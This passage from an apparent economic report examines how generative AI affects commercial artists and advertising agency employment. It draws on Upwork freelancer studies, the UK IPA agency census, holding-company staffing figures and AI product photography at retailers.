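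The volume of content seems to be growing. Agile Brand Guide reports that in a survey by XR, a company that sells advertising software, 81 percent of marketers said their content production had increased over the past year, but only 30 percent thought their resources were keeping pace. XR benefits when marketers feel overwhelmed. If the answers are roughly right, content is growing faster than the jobs optimists expect it to create, and existing staff are handling much of the extra work.

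### How many versions an audience can use

Advertising platforms encourage companies to order more images and videos. According to Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing*, Meta recommends running 20 to 40 distinct ones at a time in its automated campaigns and replacing each within three weeks. A company that followed this advice all year would need at least 350 to 700. The social media manager who described the advice said it was pushing some brands towards AI production.

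Many large advertisers are instead reusing their most expensive work. About 18 percent of Super Bowl campaigns ran for six months or more in 2025, three times as many as in 2023. Celebrity fees and television time have become expensive, so companies try to get more use out of each film. Digiday cites a Comcast study in which viewers who saw an advertisement twice were better at recalling the brand unprompted than those who saw it once. That gives advertisers another reason to show a good advertisement again before paying for a new one.

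Personalised advertising partly avoids the problem, because each customer can see a different version without watching more advertisements. But the more versions there are, the fewer people see each one. Suppose a company buys a million views for $10,000, and a designer on $30 an hour spends three minutes checking each version, at a cost of $1.50. With 20 versions, each gets 50,000 views, and checking them all costs $30. With Zuckerberg's 4,000 versions, each gets 250 views, and checking them all costs $6,000, more than half the price of the views. The company would probably check a sample or leave the job to software. Very high volumes therefore create much less work for human checkers than they would if people checked every image.

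### New posts at agencies

If staff move from making images to directing them, agencies might create new posts, and the IPA describes about ten. Some already exist. Havas Market has an "AI Product & Partnerships Director", who decides which tools to buy or build, and specialists who help brands appear in chatbots' answers. The company UnboundIA recently hired a data scientist. Other posts are still predictions, such as "AI Quality Leads", who would check generated work for risks to the brand, and "Agentic Workflow Architects", who would design how AI agents work together.

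The IPA doesn't say how many people hold these posts, so nobody can compare their number with the number of jobs agencies have cut. Few of the posts would suit an illustrator or retoucher without retraining. The AI Quality Lead comes closest to the checking work that optimists expect artists to do, but it is one of the posts Havas only anticipates.

Much of the new work may not come with a new job title. Love expects agencies to add AI duties to existing jobs, and UnboundIA's marketing director refuses to hire an "agent manager" because every manager should learn to manage AI agents. Adobe found that job advertisements asking for AI skills were for familiar jobs such as graphic designer and video editor. This fits the idea that artists will direct and check AI output, but it gives employers no reason to hire more artists unless the amount of directing and checking grows faster than each artist's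 output.

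## The case that a few will gain while routine work shrinks

A third view is that some commercial artists will fare much better than others, rather than all losing their work or all keeping it. A few artists and firms would use AI to take on far more work, while people who resize, retouch and draw to order would find fewer buyers. The number of salaried jobs could then fall even as the most sought-after artists earned more.

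The argument has four steps.

1. AI multiplies the output of whoever directs it, so one art director can produce pictures that used to take a team of designers.
2. The art director can therefore serve more clients.
3. When many clients can hire the same person, they choose the best or the best known.
4. Routine work loses its price, because clients can generate an adequate picture themselves.

An experiment gives the first step some support. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople who used the same image generator. In only eight trials, the artists made more accurate copies of pictures and came up with more varied ideas. An artist may therefore get more out of the software than a marketing assistant would. But the argument depends on the best artists gaining more from AI than ordinary professionals do, and the experiment didn't compare those two groups.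 It also used software to score how much the pictures differed, which is not what a client pays for.

The second step has a limit. Suppose a campaign takes an art director 20 hours of meetings and decisions with the client and 80 hours of overseeing production. If AI cuts the 80 hours to 10, the art director can run about three campaigns in the time one used to take. Even if production took no time, the art director could run only five.

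### Rosen's superstar model

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a small lead in talent can bring an enormous lead in income. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) describes the two conditions his model needs. First, customers must find a lesser performer a poor substitute for a better one, as several mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one. Second, the technology must let very few sellers serve the whole market. Before the phonograph, a town's best singer might be the best its people ever heard, but recordings let them hear Enrico Caruso.

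The economists Boldrin and Levine later showed that superstars can emerge even without monopoly power. In their model, cheaper copying at first raises the pay of all performers because the market grows. As copying gets cheaper still, it crowds out the least efficient performers, and eventually the star captures the entire market. If commercial art followed this path, ordinary artists' pay could rise for a few years and then fall.

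Commercial art only partly meets the copying condition. A finished advertisement costs almost nothing to copy, but a coffee company doesn't want the picture its rival already uses. Each client therefore needs new work, which takes some of the artist's time. A stock photograph is closer to a Caruso recording because many companies can use the same one.

Whether the star gets rich depends on the other condition, that customers care about the difference in talent. Suppose 20 clients each want one campaign a year, and two freelance illustrators, Anna and Ben, compete for them. Without AI, each can do ten campaigns, so the clients need both. Ben charges $5,000 per campaign. If clients think Anna's work is worth $200 more, she can charge $5,200. With AI, either illustrator could do all 20 campaigns. Ben would cut his price to keep his clients, but not below $1,000. Anna can then win every client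 by charging just under $1,200.

| Extra value of Anna's work per campaign | Anna's income without AI | Ben's income without AI | Anna's income with AI | Ben's income with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $52,000 | $50,000 | just under $24,000 | nothing |
| $4,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 | just under $100,000 | nothing |

Anna gets the whole market in both cases, but AI raises her income only if each client values her work at over $3,000 more than Ben's. When the difference is small, competition passes most of the savings to the clients. The number of clients is fixed at 20 in this example. If cheaper campaigns attracted many more, Ben would have work again.

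Economists disagree about whether stars owe their position to talent at all. Rosen thought stars were more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their success suggests. Adler disagrees with him in *Stardom and Talent* (2005). An advertiser may have good reasons to pay for fame alone. A well-known illustrator's name can attract attention to the campaign, and a marketing manager can defend the choice more easily if sales disappoint. AI can't easily reproduce that advantage, but few staff artists have it, because the public rarely learns who designed an advertisement.

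### If AI makes artists more alike

The same tools could also shrink Anna's lead. If AI improves Ben's work more than hers, so that the extra value of her work falls from $4,000 to $200, her income drops from $90,000 to less than $24,000. She still wins every client, but only by a small difference in price.

*The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) describes this process in a general economic model. Technical change often simplifies jobs, which raises productivity but also makes workers more interchangeable. Firms can then fill vacancies more easily and workers lose bargaining power, so wages can fall even though each person produces more.

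In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) add that AI lowers the expertise people need to enter an occupation, so more of them can compete for the same work. Wages then depend on whether productivity rises faster than the skill's scarcity falls. In design, someone who never learned to draw could apply for jobs that used to require drawing.

Both the superstar argument and its rival imply that the price of routine work will fall, but they differ over skilled artists. If superstars are emerging, clients should care more about reputation, and the best artists should take work from the rest. Under the rival argument, artists are becoming interchangeable, so clients should care more about price and the best artists should lose some of their advantage. Freelance platforms are a good place to test these predictions, because they record each person's reputation,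 price and jobs.

### The first image generators and Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace for short projects. They used difference-in-differences to estimate the effects of two groups of tools. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, mainly affected writers, editors and proofreaders. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released in April and July 2022, affected freelancers who offered design, image editing and art. They compared each group of freelancers with those in less affected occupations and left the other group out of the comparison.

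| Change relative to less affected freelancers | Writers and editors, after ChatGPT | Designers and artists, after the image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Earnings per month | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 percentage points | −1.4 percentage points |

The percentages are approximate because Hui and colleagues used a scale that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros. They needed one because most freelancers start no job in most months. In the image sample, 24 percent of freelancers worked in an average month, so a drop of 1.4 points means about one in 17 of those working no longer found work. The results held when the researchers matched freelancers with similar records, and the losses grew over the months they studied.

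Designers and artists with higher past earnings, more demanding past jobs or a better success rate lost more than others. Other signs of quality (the number of past jobs, a "Top Rated" badge and the hourly rate) made no clear difference. The estimates imply that a designer who had earned twice as much as another before the launch lost roughly an extra 0.8 percent of jobs and 2.3 percent of earnings.

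*Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, gives much larger figures. It repeats the paper's statement that freelancers lost a further 0.5 percent of jobs and 1.7 percent of income for every 1 percent of additional past earnings. Those losses are about a hundred times too large, because the paper's table for writers uses a logarithm-like scale on which one unit means past earnings almost three times as high, not 1 percent higher. Top freelancers lost only modestly more than others, but under the superstar argument they should have gained.

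In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and Reshef suggest that AI is "leveling the playing field". Less experienced freelancers can now come close to the quality of the best, so clients see less reason to pay a premium. Alternatively, top freelancers may have done work that AI replaces more easily, or they may have lost clients because they kept their prices high. The data can't settle this because they don't show who used AI.

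The study covers only the first six to eight months after each release, when image generators were much weaker than they are now. It leaves out closed accounts and work outside Upwork. Upwork clients also buy single tasks, while a staff designer does many, so an employer can't let a designer go as easily as a client can skip a commission.

### Skill and price up to 2026

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed Upwork for much longer, with data on 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They sorted each profile's information into four groups: self-description, education and past work, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. For each quarter, they used these groups to predict how many contracts a freelancer would get.

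They measured each group's weight by repeating the prediction with all 16 combinations of the four groups and averaging how much each group changed the result. They then used difference-in-differences to test whether the weights changed more in job categories highly exposed to AI. The table compares the most exposed categories with unexposed ones.

| Change after ChatGPT's release | Whole period | April 2025 to March 2026 |
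|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Weight of the three groups of skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Weight of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead in demand of freelancers with strong skill signals | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead in demand of higher-priced freelancers | −3.2% (not statistically significant) | −7.9% |

The weight of skill fell partly because exposed freelancers got fewer contracts. The four weights add up to the predicted number of contracts relative to the average, so their total has to fall when that number does. The rise in the weight of price is more informative because it goes against this general decline. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers, though clearly only in the last year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, expensive freelancers should have gained work instead.

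Siddiq and Zhang also tested how easily chance could produce these results by randomly shuffling the exposure scores among job categories. For the last year, about 12 percent of the shuffles changed the lead of higher-priced freelancers by at least as much as the real scores did. Only 0.5 percent matched or exceeded both the shift towards cheaper freelancers and the shift away from those with strong skill signals. The two shifts together are therefore better evidence than either alone.

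The study is seriously limited as evidence about commercial artists because its exposure scores measure what a language model can do without other software. Translation scores 0.8 out of 1, illustration 0.05 and graphic design zero, which puts graphic designers in the unexposed comparison group. The results therefore mostly describe people who work with text. If image generators had a similar effect on designers, they changed the comparison group too, and the study probably understates the overall change.

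The sample also leaves out anyone who had no contract in 2022 and anyone who closed their account before March 2026. Leaving out the closed accounts may hide some of the heaviest losses. The descriptions, credentials and prices come from March 2026 profiles, though the researchers found that hourly rates had changed little over time.

The image result from Hui and colleagues is therefore still the more direct evidence about artists, though it is older. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that AI has so far created superstars among freelancers. But employers know their staff and don't have to judge them by a profile, so a good art director's reputation may hold its value better inside a company.

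*GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), an article in *Work and Occupations* on valuation, inequality and adoption, starts from the long-held belief that human judgement, interpretation and expression protect creative work from automation. Generative AI challenges that belief. An art director can keep earning a premium if clients think they are paying for judgement, but will struggle to do so if they think they are paying only for a picture.

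*Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* finds no general collapse in artists' earnings so far and suggests that AI has mainly changed their tasks and how they organise their work. It warns that a gap between winners and losers may appear later and depend heavily on platform rules and licensing.

### Who keeps the savings

How an agency charges determines who benefits first when it uses AI. It may charge by the hour, agree a fixed price for a piece of work, or take a payment based on results, such as a share of extra sales. In the earlier example of the 180 coffee advertisements, the agency might bill its designer's time at $90 an hour, about three times the designer's pay. AI cuts the work from 45 hours to 9.

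| Method of charging | Client pays | Designer's pay and AI subscription | Left for the agency's other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, without AI | $4,050 | $1,362 | $2,688 |
| By the hour, with AI | $810 | $292 | $518 |
| Old price as a fixed fee, with AI | $4,050 | $292 | $3,758 |
| Half the old price, with AI | $2,025 | $292 | $1,733 |

AI lowers the agency's cost by $1,070. Under hourly billing, the client saves $3,240 and the agency loses the $2,170 difference, so the agency has little reason to work faster unless it can sell the freed hours to another client. An agency on a fixed fee keeps the whole saving until the client asks for a lower price. An agency paid by results also keeps the saving, but it earns little if the campaign fails.

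Clients such as Mondelez already want lower agency fees, and individual artists face the same pressure. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) cites research by Lu which found that clients lowered artists' rates because AI made the work more efficient, and that this affected freelancers and people early in their careers most. Hui and colleagues likewise conclude that employers are better placed than workers to capture the gains in the short run.

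Agencies have invested heavily in AI in the hope of keeping a share. Campaign Asia's *Has adland's AI investment paid off?* reports that holding companies have put millions into AI over two years but still struggle to prove that it pays, while layoffs mount and token costs rise. AI companies bill heavy users by the token, a small unit of text or other data. The $20 subscription in the example above hardly matters, but a large agency that generates and discards thousands of drafts pays for each one, so some of the saving goes to the AI company. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, a study from the financial software company Ramp, notes that there is little evidence on what businesses spend on AI and how this affects their workforce.

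Advertising platforms gain when clients spend their savings on more media space, but platforms that sell human work, such as Upwork, can lose. Upwork earned about $689 million in 2023, and Hui and colleagues calculate that it could lose roughly $34 million a year if AI had the same effect on all its job categories.

Staff artists are in the weakest position to share in the savings. When AI shortens the work on the 180 files, the designer's salary doesn't change at first, but the agency has 36 paid hours to fill or cut. To get a raise, a designer usually needs another employer who would pay more. An art director whose campaigns are known in the trade may find one, but a production artist will have more trouble if anyone with the same software can finish the files.

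### Star artists and star firms

Work can concentrate in a few firms without making any artist a star. Software that generates advertisements fits Rosen's model better than an art director does, because a company can write it once and serve millions of customers at the same time, as Meta already does with its tools. A holding company that builds its own AI system can spread the cost over hundreds of clients, while a small agency has to rent one.

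Large firms may grow because their workers become more alike. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, explains how this happens in the model by Fukui and colleagues. When very large firms standardise their tasks further, their output per worker rises by more than 25 percent and hiring becomes much cheaper, while their pay premium over small firms falls from 50 percent to 30 percent. In standard models a large firm has to raise wages to expand, but in this one it can expand with workers who are easy to replace.

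The model describes the economy in general, so these figures are not forecasts for advertising. But they show how the third view could be right about firms and wrong about artists, if a few holding companies and software firms took most of the work while skilled designers lost their pay premium. The Upwork studies are evidence against the idea that star freelancers will gain, but they don't test whether work is becoming concentrated in fewer firms.

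A large firm's growth also doesn't show what happens to the total number of jobs. A holding company that wins a client from a small agency may hire all five of the agency's designers, which leaves the total unchanged, or do the same work with two of them, which eliminates three jobs.

The three views differ mainly on how often a person has to correct AI's work, how much more advertisers will buy, and whether clients will pay extra for a better artist. Most staff artists lose their jobs if the software rarely needs correction and buyers accept its remaining faults. They keep their jobs if advertisers order several times as many images and people still have to handle the additional ones. A few artists gain if clients can tell the best from the rest even when all of them use AI, and will pay more for the best. The number of jobs would fall under both mass replacement and gains for a few, so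 distinguishing between them would also require knowing whether the remaining artists were earning more and whether the extra money went to a handful of them.

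## Whether advertising agencies are cutting staff because of AI

Creative agencies in Britain lost one in seven of their staff in the year to September 2025, according to Brandcom's *UK Ad Agencies Undergo Their Biggest Exodus Of Staff* (2026), a repost of a Guardian article. It was their steepest fall since the IPA, their trade body, began counting them separately from media agencies in 2004. The article linked the losses to AI, but agencies also merged, lost clients and reorganised that year, so AI is only one possible cause.

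The numbers come from the IPA Agency Census, a yearly count of employees at member agencies. The IPA (2026) published the latest results in February.

| On 1 September | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 26,787 | 24,963 | −6.8% |
| Creative and other non-media agencies | 14,775 | 12,659 | −14.3% |
| Media agencies | 12,012 | 12,304 | +2.4% |
| Staff aged 25 and under | 3,632 | 2,936 | −19.2% |
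| Vacancies | 1,149 | 680 | −40.8% |

Nearly nine in ten agencies said AI was considerably affecting how they worked, but only 8 percent had cut staff directly because of it in the previous 12 months. For the next 12 months, 24 percent expected to do so, with a higher share among creative agencies (30 percent) than media agencies (10 percent). That period ended in autumn 2026, so the next census should show how many did.

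These percentages are shares of agencies, not of jobs. The IPA surveyed 201 agencies, according to Research Live's *UK advertising industry headcount declines, finds IPA census*, so the average member had about 124 employees. At that size, 8 percent of the members would employ about 2,000 people, and they would have had to dismiss almost all of them to account for the net loss of 1,824 jobs. The cuts that agencies attribute to AI therefore probably explain only a small part of the loss, unless some of the largest agencies made them.

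Most of the 2,116 jobs lost at creative and other non-media agencies probably weren't artists' jobs either. The IPA's *Agency Census 2011* counted 3,445 staff in these agencies' creative departments and studios, about a quarter of their workforce. That number includes copywriters and web programmers. If the share is still the same and the losses were spread evenly across departments, about 550 of the lost jobs were in creative departments and studios.

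### Resignations and unfilled posts

Most of the fall seems to have come from agencies hiring fewer people. We can estimate hiring from staff turnover, the share of employees who leave in a year, which the census reports. Multiplying turnover by the average number of staff gives a rough number of leavers, and adding the change in total staff gives a rough number of joiners. For creative and other non-media agencies, this estimate uses turnover from the 2024 and 2025 censuses and the IPA's staff figures for 2023 and 2024.

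| Creative and other non-media agencies | Year to September 2024 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 24.9% | 27.6% |
| People who left (estimate) | 3,670 | 3,790 |
| Change in total staff | +77 | −2,116 |
| People who joined (estimate) | 3,750 | 1,670 |

The number of people leaving these agencies hardly changed, but the number joining fell by more than half, and advertised vacancies fell by 47 percent. Agencies can cut staff this way without dismissing anyone. With turnover of 27.6 percent, an agency that stopped hiring would lose more than a quarter of its staff in a year.

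It is less clear how many people the agencies dismissed, because the IPA's announcement contains two inconsistent figures for redundancies (dismissals because an employer no longer needs a post). Turnover across all agencies was 24.8 percent including redundancies and 24.2 percent excluding them, so redundancies were about one in 40 departures. But among agencies that gave details, redundancies were 14.3 percent of departures, or one in seven. Applied to the roughly 6,400 total departures, the first share implies about 150 redundancies and the second about 920.

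The higher number is more believable. In 2024, when the workforce was still growing slightly, redundancies made up about one in eight departures, so they are unlikely to have almost disappeared in a year of heavy losses. Yet even 920 redundancies would equal only half of the net fall. Resignations accounted for 58.5 percent of departures in the detailed returns. Some of those people may have left because they expected cuts, and AI may have been one reason their agencies didn't replace them.

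The fall among staff aged 25 and under could also come from a cut in hiring. People leave this age group when they turn 26, so it shrinks quickly when agencies hire fewer beginners.

### Agencies that leave the IPA

The census covers only agencies that belong to the IPA on 1 September. If an agency gives up its membership, its staff drop out of the total even if they keep their jobs. In 2011, for example, the number of creative and other non-media members fell from 198 to 186, and their total staff fell slightly even though the average agency had grown by four people.

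Changes in the IPA's membership may explain part of the loss of 2,116 jobs in 2025. The departure of about 17 average-sized agencies would account for all of it, but the announcement doesn't give the number of creative agencies that joined or left. Departures would also make the estimate of new hires too low, because staff at a departed agency are missing from the total but aren't counted as leavers. The IPA also estimates some of the numbers, since full returns covered agencies with 88 percent of all staff.

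Vacancies fell by 47 percent, which suggests that changes in membership aren't the main explanation. If agencies with 14 percent of the staff had left and nothing else had changed, vacancies should have fallen by only about 14 percent.

### Hiring after the pandemic

In *An 'exodus' in advertising?*, the journalist Omar Oakes makes the fullest case against blaming AI. He points out that the newspaper applied the 14 percent fall to all agency staff, when the total fell by only 7 percent. He also argues that agencies hired too many people after the Covid lockdowns and have now returned to their normal size. LBBOnline's *IPA Agency Census reveals accelerated pace of change* reports that staff numbers rose 19.2 percent in a single year during that boom.

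| On 1 September | Creative and other non-media agencies | Media agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13,509 | 11,357 | 24,866 |
| 2020 | 12,298 | 9,890 | 22,188 |
| 2021 | 12,278 | 9,784 | 22,062 |
| 2022 | 14,643 | 11,647 | 26,290 |
| 2023 | 14,698 | 11,932 | 26,630 |
| 2024 | 14,775 | 12,012 | 26,787 |
| 2025 | 12,659 | 12,304 | 24,963 |

The table combines the IPA's figures for 2019 and from its 2021 and 2023 censuses with the later figures. Oakes is right that total staff numbers are almost exactly what they were before the pandemic, but creative agencies now have 6 percent fewer staff than in 2019, and media agencies have 8 percent more.

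Creative and media agencies both grew by about 19 percent in 2022. If overhiring fully explained the cuts at creative agencies, media agencies should have shrunk too, and creative agencies would probably not have waited three years to cut staff. Something must have affected creative agencies in particular. Generative AI is an obvious candidate, but so is a shift in budgets from creative work to media.

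Agencies in Ireland had access to the same AI tools and grew. Members of their trade body employed over 3,000 people in 2025, 11 percent more than a year earlier, according to PRII (2025), the Irish public relations institute. Iapi (2025), which ran the survey, reported that only a third of members answered, but that these included all the large agencies and employed 65 percent of the workforce. More than half of Irish agencies also work for clients abroad. This is weak evidence about London, but it shows that agencies could use AI and still add staff, at least until the summer of 2025.

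### The five holding companies

The large holding companies differ even more. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, compared Omnicom, Publicis, WPP, Havas and dentsu and found that all five use AI in strategy, production, media, data and administration. Brinsa is a consultant who works with agency groups, and he made the comparison with Anthropic's Claude, but the growth and staff figures come from the companies' reports.

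| Group | Organic growth, third quarter of 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Omnicom | +7.2% | Announced more than 4,000 cuts in December 2025 |
| Publicis | +5% | Its London agency was hiring in early 2026 |
| WPP | −2.1% | Fell from 108,000 to 99,000 during 2025 |

Organic growth leaves out the effect of buying and selling businesses. The three companies calculate it differently, and Omnicom also excludes businesses it still owns but plans to sell, which may make its growth look better. Havas seems to be the group that Brinsa describes as growing slowly with about the same number of people. Dentsu, like WPP, seems to be shrinking and cutting jobs.

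AI alone does not determine how many people an agency needs, since groups with similar tools have changed in different ways. Omnicom, the fastest-growing group, is cutting the most jobs after buying its rival Interpublic in November 2025. A merger can remove thousands of jobs while sales rise, because the combined company needs only one finance department and one management team. Omnicom also folded the agency networks DDB, MullenLowe and FCB into others, according to The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out*.

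This explains much of what happened at Omnicom, but less of the British census results. Oakes complains that reports on the census ignored the Omnicom cuts, but the company announced them three months after the census date. Earlier cuts at Omnicom and Interpublic may have contributed, as may those at WPP, which shed 7,000 jobs worldwide between June 2024 and June 2025, a period that overlaps with most of the census year. Neither source gives the number of these jobs that were in Britain.

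Publicis's 5 percent growth in the third quarter of 2026 came largely from media, commerce and related services. These made up 62 percent of its net revenue and grew by a high single-digit percentage, according to MediaPost's *Publicis Grew 5% In Q3, Maintains Full-Year Outlook* (2026). If "high single-digit" means about 8 percent, the other 38 percent of the business barely grew. An agency group can therefore do well without needing more artists.

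WPP lost several large clients in 2025, and its revenue for the year fell by 8.1 percent to £13.55 billion, according to AdNews' *‘Hundreds’ more jobs to go at WPP* (2026). Its headcount fell by 8.3 percent, so revenue per employee stayed at about £137,000. If AI had let fewer people do the same work for the same fees, revenue per employee should have risen. The flat figure fits lost clients better than it fits AI, although it would also fit AI if clients had demanded lower fees. Exchange rates and the sale of businesses also affect the comparison.

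WPP's revenue decline slowed in 2026, from 6.7 percent in the first quarter to 2.8 percent in the second, as the company began to win more clients. Reuters' *WPP says turnaround on track as third-quarter revenue decline narrows* (2026) reports that it also kept Coca-Cola as a client. Yet WPP is still cutting jobs. It reportedly plans up to 1,000 more cuts, which dpa-AFX's *WPP Reportedly Plans Up To 1,000 More Job Cuts* (2026) reports are expected by the end of the year.

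These cuts are part of a plan to save £500 million a year by merging back offices and layers of management. WPP intends to reinvest the savings in areas such as media and technology services for companies, according to AdNews' *WPP’s emerging ‘integrated’ business is still shrinking but at a slower rate* (2026), so even a full recovery might bring back few jobs for artists. WPP also sold more than 15 businesses in the first half of 2026. Their employees no longer count towards its headcount but may still have their jobs.

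All five groups use AI, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with to see how much difference it makes.

### Lost clients, in-house teams and work abroad

Lost clients explain one company's decline much better than a decline across a whole country's agencies, because when WPP loses an account, a rival usually gains it and needs people to do the work. If the rival belongs to the IPA, the loss and the gain roughly cancel out in the census.

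The total falls only if the work leaves IPA agencies altogether. Oakes thinks much of it has, because brands are building in-house teams and small independent agencies are growing. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* traces this shift back two decades, long before generative AI. But Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* notes that most observers expect it to intensify because AI lets small teams do more. If a supermarket moves its design work in-house and, with AI, needs only three designers to replace ten at its agency, the agency has lost a client and AI has removed seven jobs.

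A holding company can also move work to a cheaper country. Adaptation is easy to move because the master advertisement and its variants are digital files, and the client may never meet the people who make them. Moving a job from London to a studio abroad lowers the company's British headcount but not its worldwide total. WPP's worldwide total also fell, by 9,000. Moving jobs within the group can't explain that drop, but handing work to outside suppliers could explain part of it.

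Weak marketing budgets don't seem to be the main cause. In the IPA's Bellwether survey (IPA, 2026), more British companies raised their marketing budgets than cut them in the second and third quarters of 2025, and the shares were equal in the fourth. Companies were cautious, but budgets didn't collapse enough to force creative agencies to cut a seventh of their staff. The money may have gone to other things, such as events, public relations or media.

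### AI as an excuse

The Media Leader suggests that some agencies may be "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts caused by poor trading. Chief executives have good reason to do this, because investors may reward a company that says new technology lets it employ fewer people and punish one that admits its clients are leaving. Share prices at WPP, Omnicom and Publicis had been falling for months when the census came out.

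The claim that agencies use AI as an excuse for job cuts fits forecasts and announcements better than it fits the IPA census. Only 8 percent of agencies told the IPA that AI had directly caused cuts, which is low if agencies were eager to blame it. WPP's own account of its savings plan emphasises reorganisation. The 24 percent of agencies that expected AI to cause cuts could still use it to justify cuts they would have made anyway.

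Agencies also have a reason to play down AI's role in staff cuts, since clients who hear that an agency needs fewer designers because of AI may ask for a lower fee. James Kirkham, founder of the agency Iconic, told the Guardian that agencies were making a mistake by using AI to get the same output with fewer people. If he is right about what agencies are doing, the 8 percent figure may be too low.

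### Lower fees and unfilled posts

The best reply to the sceptics is that AI can reduce employment without any agency attributing job cuts to it. Suppose a creative agency has 100 employees and annual staff turnover of 27.6 percent. Its largest client learns that AI software now does most of the resizing and negotiates a lower fee, which costs the agency 15 percent of its revenue. In the next year, 28 people leave and the agency replaces only 13. It has lost 15 jobs without dismissing anyone, and its managers can honestly tell the IPA that falling revenue caused the reduction, even though the client asked for the lower fee because of AI.

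Forrester's *The AI Cost Center Crisis* reports that 75 percent of marketing agencies pay for generative AI without passing the cost on to clients, up from about 41 percent in 2024. An agency that pays for AI and earns nothing extra from it has less money for salaries.

This reply is weak because it could explain almost any loss of jobs. Fees were under pressure before generative AI. Forrester describes small projects replacing profitable long-term contracts, while clients' purchasing departments kept pushing for lower prices. Supporters of the AI explanation therefore need to show that fees fell faster for work AI does well, such as adaptation, than for work that depends on meetings and judgement. The holding companies don't provide that evidence, and Brinsa found that none of them discloses how it divides its AI savings between profit, investment and lower fees.

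The evidence suggests that British creative agencies cut hiring sharply. AI is one of several plausible causes, but the evidence doesn't show that it directly replaced 2,000 people.

### Data that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, but most of the necessary data would have to come from inside the agencies.

| Cause | Posts that go first | Finished work per employee | Jobs elsewhere |
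|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Adaptation, retouching and junior design | Rises | No matching increase |
| Merger | Duplicate managers and office staff | Rises slightly | No matching increase |
| Lost client | Everyone on that client's team | Little change | Increase at the agency that won the client |
| Move in-house | Teams whose work the client takes over | Little change | Increase at the advertiser |
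| Move abroad | Adaptation and other production | Little change | Increase in the cheaper country |
| Weak budgets | Posts across creative and media agencies | Little change or a fall | Cuts at rivals as well |

AI and offshoring threaten the same jobs, so researchers can't separate their effects using only a list of lost jobs. They would also need to know where the work went and how many finished advertisements each remaining employee produced. To detect the effect of lower fees, they would need to know what an agency charged for comparable work, such as adapting one advertisement into 20 sizes, before and after it adopted AI. They could then compare agencies that adopted AI early with similar ones that waited.

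The IPA could start by updating the breakdown it published in 2011, which gave staff numbers for designers, art directors and copywriters, studio staff and 23 other groups. The same figures for 2024 and 2025 would show whether artists lost more jobs than account managers did. Including only agencies that were members in both years would keep changes in membership from affecting the comparison.

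## What high-volume content studios and in-house teams have done

High-volume content studios give a clearer test of how AI affects artists' jobs than agencies do, because agency headcounts also include account managers and accountants. A studio that photographs shoes for an online shop takes thousands of pictures to the same pattern, its managers know what each one costs, and the pictures don't need to be original. If AI can replace staff artists at scale anywhere, it should do so first in studios like this.

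### What a product picture costs

About You, a German online fashion retailer owned by Zalando, plans to make all its product images with AI by the end of 2026. According to Halm's *About You ersetzt Produktfotografie durch KI*, the company expects the cost per product to fall from €70–80 to about €1. If a retoucher costs €30 an hour, €75 pays for two and a half hours of work on each product, while €1 pays for two minutes, enough for little more than a glance. The €1 figure is a target, however, and may leave out the cost of building the system.

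AI also changes which costs grow with output. In *Evolution in Action*, Mikuckyte (2026) describes this change at Lounge by Zalando, Zalando's discount shop, where she leads creative direction. A conventional shoot requires samples, models, a studio and sometimes travel, so twice as many campaigns cost roughly twice as much. Her team has replaced many of these costs with a fixed investment in technology. As a hypothetical example, a retailer could pay €1 million a year for its AI system and specialists, plus €1 per product, instead of €75 per product for photography.

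| Products a year | Photography | AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | €375,000 | €1,005,000 | +168% |
| 13,500 | €1,012,500 | €1,013,500 | almost none |
| 100,000 | €7,500,000 | €1,100,000 | −85% |

The studios with the most work, and presumably the most staff, therefore have the strongest reason to switch. Smaller retailers can avoid the fixed cost by renting a system. The 85 percent saving covers the whole shoot, including models, shipping and studio rent, so it doesn't mean artists lose 85 percent of their hours.

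Mikuckyte reported in April 2026 that AI had shortened production at Lounge from 15 days to three, but that Lounge used it for only 20 to 30 percent of its daily theme campaigns.

### BlueFocus

In April 2023 BlueFocus, a large Chinese marketing group, sent an internal email ordering an indefinite stop to spending on outside designers, copywriters and short-term contractors "to fully embrace generative AI". Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that an employee had verified the email and that the company was already working with Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot and similar tools. Pandaily's *Ad Agency BlueFocus Halts Outsourcing Copywriting to Adopt Generative AI* adds that the group's securities department confirmed the email to a Chinese news outlet. These confirmations don't prove that every department obeyed the order.

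The email went to the procurement department for East China, so it may not have covered the whole group. According to the email, BlueFocus also wanted to stop the "hollowing out" of its core capabilities. The company had come to depend on outsiders for work that its managers wanted its own staff to be able to do.

A year later the company had softened its position. In *Half of digital marketing work and positions will be replaced by AI* (Wang, 2024), its chief executive, Pan Fei, defended the decision but said BlueFocus was "not 100% opposed to outsourcing" and would still hire outside firms for work they did better. He said the company used AI-made content in 68 percent of client projects and had become about 50 percent more efficient. Asked about layoffs, he forecast that half of all digital marketing positions would disappear but mentioned no cuts at BlueFocus.

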